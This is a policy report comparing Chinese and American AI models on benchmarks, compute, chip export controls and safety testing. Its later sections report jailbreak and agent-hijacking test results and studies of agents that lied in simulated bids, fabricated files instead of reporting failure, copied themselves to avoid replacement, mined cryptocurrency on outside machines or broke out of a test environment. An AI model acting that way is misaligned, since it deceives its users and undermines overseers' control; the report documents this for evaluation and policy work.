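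GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did better. CAISI combined results from 15 benchmarks across 35 models and judged GLM-5.2's overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. In cyberattack ability, GLM-5.2 was close to Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

The British results are similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on taking over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven on the network, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

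In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. On a test of turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The institutes did not convert these results into a gap in months. Their overall cyber score for K3 is based only on the browser test. They also ran the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so an ordinary user would get less from those models than the comparison suggests.

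METR measures a model's capability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model can complete half the time. This measure has no maximum score. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to METR's data and found open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones. Mozilla estimates that the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But scaling01's trend lines on Epoch's index never cross. Extrapolations that depend this much on the choice of test deserve little weight. Mozilla also has an interest in the result, because it campaigns for open models.

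| Source | Models | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, average from 2023 | General index | 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General; cyber only | 6 months; 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber only | 4–7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Epoch's index; Artificial Analysis | 4.4–5.3 months; 1.2–1.6 months |
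| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's fit | Open-weight models | METR task length | 4.4 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on an Epoch AI report | GLM-5.3 | General capability | 6–7 months |

Six months is a fair summary of the general capability gaps in this table. The newest entry compares GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, with Claude Opus 5.5, so the entry predates Fable 5.2.

### How others arrive at a year, or at 3 percent

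In September 2026 President Trump said the American lead was a year or more. His former AI adviser David Sacks had said in June that it was six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Trump's figure is well above almost every measurement of released models, but one way of analyzing the same data gives a figure close to his.

The usual measure of the lag is the age of the American model that the best Chinese model now equals. A forward-looking measure is the time China will take to equal today's best American model. The two would be the same if both countries improved at the same steady rate, but they differ when the leader speeds up, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to a limited group in April 2026. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match it around 7 March 2027, 11 months after that release,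 with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. Anthropic's staff had access to a version from 24 February 2026, and the projected lag from that date is just over a year.

So a gap of "a year or more" is a possible forecast for the strongest American systems, but it poorly describes the models people could use in September. The forecast is also less certain because it assumes that Chinese progress continues on its old trend. AISI says its figure of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring.

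Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage rather than as a lag, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in the spring, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 in May, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3 percent in October. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5. The scores are only four points apart, but GLM-5.2 got nearly twice as many questions wrong.

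Even on a good index, a gap in points doesn't convert into months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 8 index points and four months since January 2026. It also found that the frontier had been gaining 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. American models probably improved faster in early 2026, which would explain the difference. When the frontier speeds up, the lag measured in months can shrink even if the difference in ability stays the same or grows.

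### Leaked tests, private tests and unreleased models

Many benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in training data, accidentally or deliberately. Developers can also train on very similar tasks. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions had stayed secret. His analysis, which predates GLM-5.2, found Chinese models four to six months behind American models on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

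CAISI found something similar in GLM-5.2. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, the model scored 75 percent against 81 for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 42 against 78. Leaks may not explain all of the wider gap on PortBench, because PortBench is also harder, and strong models' scores differ more on a hard test than on one they have nearly all mastered.

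The pattern doesn't hold on every test. When Artificial Analysis tested the models on office tasks, K3 scored 1,543 and Fable 5 scored 1,574. By the usual interpretation of these ratings, Fable 5 would win only about 54 percent of direct comparisons. Leaked questions can't explain K3's score, because Artificial Analysis keeps the test files private. But K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8, so the result shows what it can do with a lot of computing time.

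Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes tuning for tests as standard across the industry, not just in China, with many companies buying training data for benchmarks where they are behind. It still predicts that the model GLM-5.3 will have a narrower range of abilities than the Claude Fable or GPT Sol models. If American companies tune as heavily as Chinese ones, public scores overstate the ability of all their models, but not necessarily how well Chinese models do relative to American ones. But Tveit Ihle's results suggest that Chinese models have gained more from tuning, at least until this summer.

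The testers have interests too. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda and points out that CAISI found a widening gap in the spring, while Artificial Analysis found a steady one. CAISI does publish its scores and methods, and some of its choices helped the Chinese model. For instance, it used a special prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 would have scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it. But outsiders can't check CAISI's private tests.

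Unreleased models are a bigger problem for a planner than leaked tests. American companies finish models before releasing them, and in 2026 they held some back because of their cyberattack capabilities. scaling01 thought this explained much of K3's apparent catch-up, since Anthropic and OpenAI probably had newer models ready. The lag between released models therefore reflects both ability and release policy. If Anthropic delays a release by three months, the measured gap shrinks by up to three months, even if nothing has changed in either country's laboratories.

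Chinese companies may also hold models back or keep them closed, which limits testing. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran them on its own servers. It began testing K3 before the weights were released, and the hosting arrangements limited CAISI to a few tests. Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen 4, is closed and available only through the company's own service. If the best Chinese models were also closed, estimates based on open-weight models would overstate the gap.

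So far there is little sign of that. In late 2025 Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 on Epoch's index, the same score as its open Qwen3 model from July. Qwen 4 seems to have disappointed users, according to Tom's Hardware, and Moonshot's open K3.1 Pro was the top Chinese model in November. Nobody outside the companies knows what they have internally, but a Chinese company short of money and computing power has good commercial reasons to release its best work quickly.

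### Distillation as a cause of the small gap

Distillation is the most disputed explanation for how Chinese developers stay close to American models with less computing power. A developer can train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, and can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's answers. Grading passes on some of the stronger model's judgement without copying its text.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 3.4 million of them by Moonshot. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still distilling its models. By July Anthropic had accused Moonshot of a coordinated operation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions on any company found to have stolen intellectual property. On 8 September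 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly described the activity as aggressive and malicious.

Moonshot had not responded publicly to Anthropic's accusation by 23 July, Exame reported. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI are well placed to see who uses their services and how, so their claims that distillation happened are fairly credible. But they can't see what the other company did with the answers, and they benefit commercially if people conclude that rivals could not have made their progress without them.

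It is hard to judge from the number of exchanges alone how much difference they made. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens. That is very little compared with the trillions used in pretraining, but a lot for post-training, where a few good examples can teach a skill. Post-training has also become more important. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that its share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent by late 2026.

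No one seems to have published a measurement of how much distillation has improved the capabilities of any frontier Chinese model. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, once with the outputs of American models and once without. Only the accused companies could do this at the scale required, so outsiders have had to rely on indirect signs.

The analyst scaling01 found that Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute and data. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would the advantage of following companies that have already shown what works, or heavy training on the skills the index measures. The result could also reflect scaling01's choice of the two fastest-growing Chinese companies. Scaling01 lists all these explanations without choosing between them.

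Another sign is K3's uneven profile. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that weak results in cyberattack and mathematics could point to distillation. This makes some sense for cyberattack, because American companies restrict what the public can get from their models on that subject, so there is less to copy. The explanation is weaker for mathematics, which they don't restrict. If a company spent most of its training on web pages and office work, its model would have the same profile.

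Better evidence may come as copying gets harder. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026, and American companies increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is valuable training material. DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with this, and Tom's Hardware expects the gap to reach as much as nine months. If companies that had relied on distillation slowed down and others did not, that would suggest distillation had helped them keep up. But the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, which makes the effect harder to measure. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because of the lost computing power.

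## Estimates of China's computing power and the effect of chip controls

Z.ai had been renting the chips it lost, and outsiders know less about rented chips than about any other part of China's computing power. Chinese companies also get chips from legal imports, smugglers and domestic makers. Any estimate of the total has to add up all four sources, three of which are poorly documented.

### Adding up the chips

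Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second at full speed, divided by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, so it is misleading for some chips. For example, the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but its memory is so fast that it may be better than an H100 at inference (running a trained model for users).

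One of the most detailed public estimates is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, from April 2026.

| Supply | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
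| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. To estimate smuggling in 2025, Zakaria ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many thousands of times and records the spread of the results. His estimate was sensitive to single events. When an alleged scheme to divert $2.6 billion worth of chips from the server maker Supermicro became public, his central estimate for the year rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

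The estimate for rented chips is the weakest. Zakaria estimated a range for each known cluster. The one that matters most is in Johor, Malaysia, and involves ByteDance and Oracle. He then multiplied the sum to account for undiscovered clusters, but there is little evidence on how large the multiplier should be. He asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would tell him.

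The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high figures. If the errors are independent, they should partly cancel, and the range would narrow to about 2.2 to 4 million. But they may not be independent, because a chip missing from a Malaysian data centre could be counted as either smuggled or rented.

The day after Zakaria's estimate appeared, his colleague Nick Corvino published one for ChinaTalk based on demand. He estimated that serving China's users kept about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. He raised this to 558,000 to allow for idle time and include chips for training. He then assumed that only 20 percent of all China's chips were working at any moment, which brought the total to 2.8 million. This is close to Zakaria's number, but the match depends on the 20 percent assumption. Corvino considered anything from 10 to 30 percent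 plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had caught about a quarter of the real flow, and this method gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers on the Chinese side by the volume each one handled, which gave about 700,000. Replacing Zakaria's figure with Epoch AI's raises the total in the table to about 3 million.

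### Huawei, SMIC and the shortage of memory

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and relies increasingly on SMIC, the country's largest chip foundry, to make them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of the computing power Nvidia will ship that year. The newest model, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100 at arithmetic.

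SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as its Taiwanese rival TSMC. For now, the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits AI chip production more. This memory consists of stacked chips that send data to a processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SMIC probably has enough capacity to make the processors themselves. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced production at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, of which a baseline plan for Ascend chips would need at most 20,000.

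Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before American controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. Heim writes in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that TSMC also produced about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei through a proxy company. China's past chip output is therefore a poor guide to what it can make on its own. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 Ascend chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and half of the 2026 total use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

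### China's share of the world total

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) uses customs records and domestic production to estimate that about 10 percent of AI compute since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates China's share at 11 percent, measured by electrical power instead of arithmetic capacity. Zakaria's estimate of 2.8 million, which includes rented chips, was about 14 percent of the world total at the time.

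The best current estimate is that chips inside China provide about a tenth of AI computing power, and chips rented abroad would add to that share. The customs figures imply an American advantage of about seven to one. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at sixteen to one, which fits the ownership figures better.

A country's total computing power is a poor guide to what one developer can do. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that OpenAI has 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent, so China could in principle match a leading American company by pooling its chips. In practice, China's chips are of many makes and belong to many firms, and RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes the state's allocation of them as inefficient.

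### American controls from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad chip controls on 7 October 2022. BIS later said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. Sellers and buyers have adapted to nearly every version since.

| Date | American decision | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts chips by arithmetic speed and by how fast they exchange data | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, with slower connections |
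| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 | Nvidia sells the H20, with much weaker arithmetic |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | Chinese firms have already stockpiled memory |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Smugglers move over $1 billion worth of chips in about three months |
| July 2025 | Lifts the H20 restriction | Beijing restricts H20 imports |
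| By 2026 | Allows limited sales of the stronger H200 under licence | Beijing reportedly tells buyers to wait |
| November 2026 | Restricts renting through foreign data centres | Beijing threatens countermeasures |

The evidence on the H200 is thin. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) confirms that Washington allowed limited shipments. A reader's comment on an Asia Society article claims that none had arrived because Beijing had told the ten approved buyers to hold off. That would be consistent with what Beijing did with the H20.

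National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the two main parts of the rule of 16 November 2026. First, suppliers need a licence if they know that chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 760 H100s. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Second, shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence whatever their purpose, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. The rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of country tiers that BIS had already said it would not enforce.

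ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's total compute but a third of what it can use to train frontier models, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Each 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, the rule would have to stop more than half of the rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the title. The effect on the capability gap would probably be smaller than the delay in compute.

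ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. An exemption for content recommendation systems could also cover much of ByteDance's computing if officials interpret it broadly. The rule does not yet apply to data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. The policy may not last. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump said that week he might allow sales of Nvidia's current Blackwell chips to China in two or three years.

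### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

Chinese developers are short of good chips. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's accelerators were about two generations behind the leading ones, and that adapting models to them took a lot of engineering time. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. There are also signs of rationing. The commenter on the Asia Society article described DeepSeek's users hitting limits for months and Z.ai restricting sign-ups. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* concludes, after visits to Moonshot and other Chinese companies, that compute shortages were holding them back.

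Developers' attempts to buy chips are better evidence of their needs than their statements. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for American permission to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, nearly as much compute as China's whole rented supply. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The companies would be unlikely to have requested so many chips if they had enough domestic ones.

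Some of the shortage would exist even without chip controls. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But it is hard to separate the effect of having less money from the effect of having fewer chips, because a company without enough servers can't sell much AI.

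The evidence that Chinese developers are adapting to the controls is mixed. Z.ai has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips. In July, Huawei showed a system that links 8,192 Ascend chips to compensate for each chip's weaker performance. At that size, the system cannot connect every chip to every other at full speed, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei does not publish the figures needed to judge how well it works. Triolo, who saw the system in Shanghai, expects Moonshot to keep training its main models on Nvidia hardware for as long as it can get enough. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the tighter controls to a shift towards Chinese chips and towards models that need less compute. Efficient methods help developers do more with a small supply of chips, but Chinese developers publish many of their methods, and American companies can apply them to far more chips.

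Much of what people call adaptation to chip controls has been finding other ways to use foreign hardware. Zakaria thought in April that long network delays would keep Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs. But Graylin's contacts told him in July that frontier training still relied largely on Blackwell-class hardware abroad. ChinaTalk reports that Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that six leading models from four Chinese companies used Blackwell chips. Good Chinese models are therefore weak evidence that chip controls can't work.

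Heim, who worked on compute policy at the RAND research institute, argues that a country short of chips can still produce a strong model because a developer can set aside enough chips for one flagship training run. The shortage instead limits how many experiments the company can run and how many users or AI agents it can serve. On this view, benchmark scores are a poor measure of the effect of chip controls.

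That effect cannot be measured properly because there is no China without controls to compare against, nor any period when the controls held firm. The 2022 rules left the H800 legal for a year, and DeepSeek bought chips in that period. News of the December 2024 rules leaked in July, in time for the stockpiling. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* describes such delays and loopholes as a pattern. Beijing also turned away chips that Washington was willing to let China buy, so American policy is not the only cause of Nvidia's falling sales there. Outside analysts have also had less information since China's commerce ministry blacklisted TechInsights, a firm that had reported on Huawei's chip designs, as American Affairs recounts.

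The average seven-month lag in capability doesn't show whether the controls have worked either, because Chinese developers might have caught up without them or might have been seven months behind anyway. The best available substitute for observing what would have happened without the controls is a model. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress calculated that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute should give a lead of about 13 months without distillation. If that is right, compute matters a good deal, but the calculation does not show how much of the advantage comes from the controls.

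Chip controls have most likely delayed Chinese developers by some months, mainly by limiting how many experiments they run and how many people they serve, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the delay.

### Whether slowing China makes AI safer

Amodei makes the main safety argument for the controls, which is that a longer lead gives American companies time to slow down. That helps only if they use the time. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. So far the evidence supports Qian more than Amodei, since Anthropic's own delay gained only a few days.

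A shortage of chips also limits how many AI agents a Chinese company can use for its own research, which would matter a lot if AI begins to accelerate AI research. The shortage does much less to prevent misuse, because a criminal who downloads an open-weight model can run it on hardware anywhere, and needs far less hardware than the developer needed for training.

No company has published figures to support the Chinese developers' claim that scarce compute leads to less safety testing. Some important tests need little compute. For example, the British institute's short cyber tests took only 350 runs per model. Safety research and repeated testing during training need more, so the claim may be true of those. But Graylin also found that developers generally treat safety as complying with rules, and a company with that attitude might well use extra chips to improve capabilities.

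Chip controls may also encourage open release, because a company without enough servers for foreign customers can publish its models' weights and let others host them. However, company leaders told Graylin that they choose between open and closed models for commercial reasons, and Alibaba, which faces the same controls, has kept some of its best models closed.

Another objection is that the controls push China towards self-sufficiency and so destroy the leverage they give the United States. Huawei's growth is consistent with this, though its output is still very small compared with Nvidia's. Beijing restricted the H20 after Washington allowed it again, which suggests that loosening the controls would not reverse the trend. But Chinese officials may have learned from the earlier bans not to depend on an American supplier. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million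 H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. If that is about right, American leverage will shrink but should last through the decade.

Export controls give Washington leverage only if it is willing to relax them. Chinese contacts told Graylin that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as their main grievance, and that taking companies off the lists was the goodwill gesture they most wanted. Washington could offer this in return for safety commitments, but it would give up part of the lead that the controls are meant to protect. The effect on talks has been mild so far. Three days after the November rule, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026). The Straits Times noted that the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips. Beijing has threatened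 countermeasures, however, and could still impose them.

Compute could also help to verify an agreement. Frontier training needs many thousands of chips, which fill large buildings and come from few factories, so inspectors could count them more easily than they could examine software. Under the November rule, suppliers are expected to keep records of who uses a data centre, which is a small step in this direction. But the estimate of China's compute ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, so more than a million could be hidden, about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The controls may make this worse. A cloud company can see which customers rent its chips and could be required to report it, but it can't monitor a Chinese developer that switches to smuggled or domestic chips. For verification, supervised renting would be better than a ban, even though it would leave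 China with more compute.

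## Safety tests of Chinese models

Estimates of China's computing power help predict how fast its models will improve, but they give little information about how dangerous an existing model is. Researchers assess that danger by running three kinds of tests on the model itself. Dangerous-capability tests measure how much the model could help someone cause harm. Safeguard tests measure how often it refuses harmful requests, both with and without a jailbreak (a prompt written to bypass the safeguards). Tests of deception and control check whether it lies, hides its failures or exceeds its instructions without being asked to.

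The claim that "Chinese models are unsafe" could mean that they have dangerous capabilities, that they lack safeguards against misuse, or that they deceive their owners. The evidence for each is quite different, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. A weak model without safeguards is fairly harmless, while a strong model that refuses every criminal request may still lie to its owner.

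### What the models could help an attacker do

Cyberattacks are the best-measured danger because testers can run an attack on a simulated network and see whether it works, whereas they can't safely do the same with a pathogen.

In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed the attack on the simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Because there were only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Four closed models had already completed the attack, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. However, the simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody was defending it, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and its designers had built in a path for the attacker.

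On the browser-flaw test, which gives points for partial progress towards a working attack, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. About two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21 percent for GLM-5.2 on the same test, so a difference of two or three points between two models means little, though K3's eight-point lead is probably real. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that results vary with the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the user's expertise.

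Chinese models are also much cheaper to run. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker could therefore try V4 Pro on about 45 targets for the price of trying Opus 4.5 on one. This matters more for simple attacks on many victims than for an attack on a hard target, where repeating an attempt doesn't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

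There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety non-profit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks. CAISI's biology test measured whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. It therefore tests safeguards and gives no direct evidence that the model would help someone make a weapon.

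### Refusals, jailbreaks and hijacked agents

Much of Chinese models' reputation for weak safeguards comes from DeepSeek. In September 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models. The most secure, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In tests of agent hijacking, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions hidden in the material they were working on.

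GLM-5.2 did much better less than a year later. CAISI gave it 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. None of CAISI's 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. CAISI then used an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. This comparison used only one kind of attack and five runs.

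But GLM-5.2 refused nothing when CAISI gave it ten exploit-development tasks, in which a model has up to 300 turns to make a working attack from a known software flaw. Other testers had similar results:

- K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or the network attack in the joint test.
- SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. (Dual-use work has both legitimate and harmful applications.) Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.
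- AISI's testing of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro went ahead largely unimpeded. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code.

These results are compatible because the 30 requests stated a harmful purpose, while exploit development is also ordinary work for people who defend computer systems. The Next Web notes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A model that refused all such work would have been useless. The zero refusal rate on these tasks therefore partly reflects a choice about which users to serve, but it also means that the safeguards offer little protection against a competent attacker.

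In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. It still answered far more than the American models, and in more detail.

All these figures are a best case for an open-weight model, since users can train the refusals away. They measure how well a downloaded model resists casual misuse, and perhaps how much care its developer took. The danger from a determined attacker depends mostly on how capable the model is.

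### Deception and acting beyond instructions

In September 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents on agents that run on Chinese models and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which such agents deceived people, copied themselves or pushed against limits. It found no evidence that any Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own or evaded shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. Most of the cases came from controlled experiments, many of them designed to provoke failures, so the rates aren't estimates of everyday behaviour.

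In a March 2026 experiment, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and other institutions had agents bid for simulated customer contracts. Each agent had information about what its product could do and what the customer required. The agents made at least one false claim in 88 percent of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, 84 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 88 percent with Kimi K2. Deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points after the agents had learned from earlier rounds. Either the rates above already include this learning or the increase refers to a different measure, because adding 20 points to any of them would exceed 100 percent. American models in the experiment produced similar results.

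A second study, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gave 11 agents tasks with broken tools or missing files. Agents built on Chinese models, like those built on American ones, guessed at answers, simulated results or fabricated files instead of reporting that they were stuck. The researchers distinguished this from hallucination, in which a model invents something and presents it as fact, because the agents had information showing that the task had failed.

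Evidence on copying and escape is more anecdotal. Fudan University researchers reported in March 2025 that an agent on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had copied itself to another computing environment, without being told to, after learning that it would be replaced. An Alibaba-linked agent called ROME connected from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside one and used computing resources to mine cryptocurrency until security systems stopped it. This happened outside a test of escape, which makes it more informative than most of the laboratory cases. The research firm Frontier Security claims that Kimi K3 got past the limits of a British-designed cyber test environment and reached information outside it, as reported in The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*.

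Studies that tested both Chinese and American models found similar results, and the most serious known incidents involved American agents, so this evidence does not show that Chinese models are more deceptive. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, told Reuters that American laboratories were seeing the same warning signs and that the Chinese systems were less capable. He did not think the Chinese cases were particularly dangerous yet, but expected misbehaviour to become harder to handle as agents improve. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that Chinese developers might need further advances before they encountered incidents like the American ones. If both are right, there have been few serious Chinese cases partly because Chinese systems are less capable, and there will be more if the gap narrows.

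### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the main attempt inside China to track severe AI risks over time. It covers models from 15 leading developers worldwide and assesses four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each risk, a model gets a capability score from tests of relevant knowledge and skill, and a safety score from tests of refusals, resistance to jailbreaks or honesty. The platform combines the two scores into a risk index, which is high for capable models with poor safeguards.

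The index can rise even if safeguards stay the same, or if they improve too slowly to offset gains in capability. In a simplified example, the index equals capability multiplied by one minus safety, with safety on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with a capability of 40 and a safety score of 0.8 has an index of 8. If its successor has a capability of 80 and the same safety score, the index doubles to 16. Bringing it back to 8 would require a safety score of 0.9, which means halving the share of failures.

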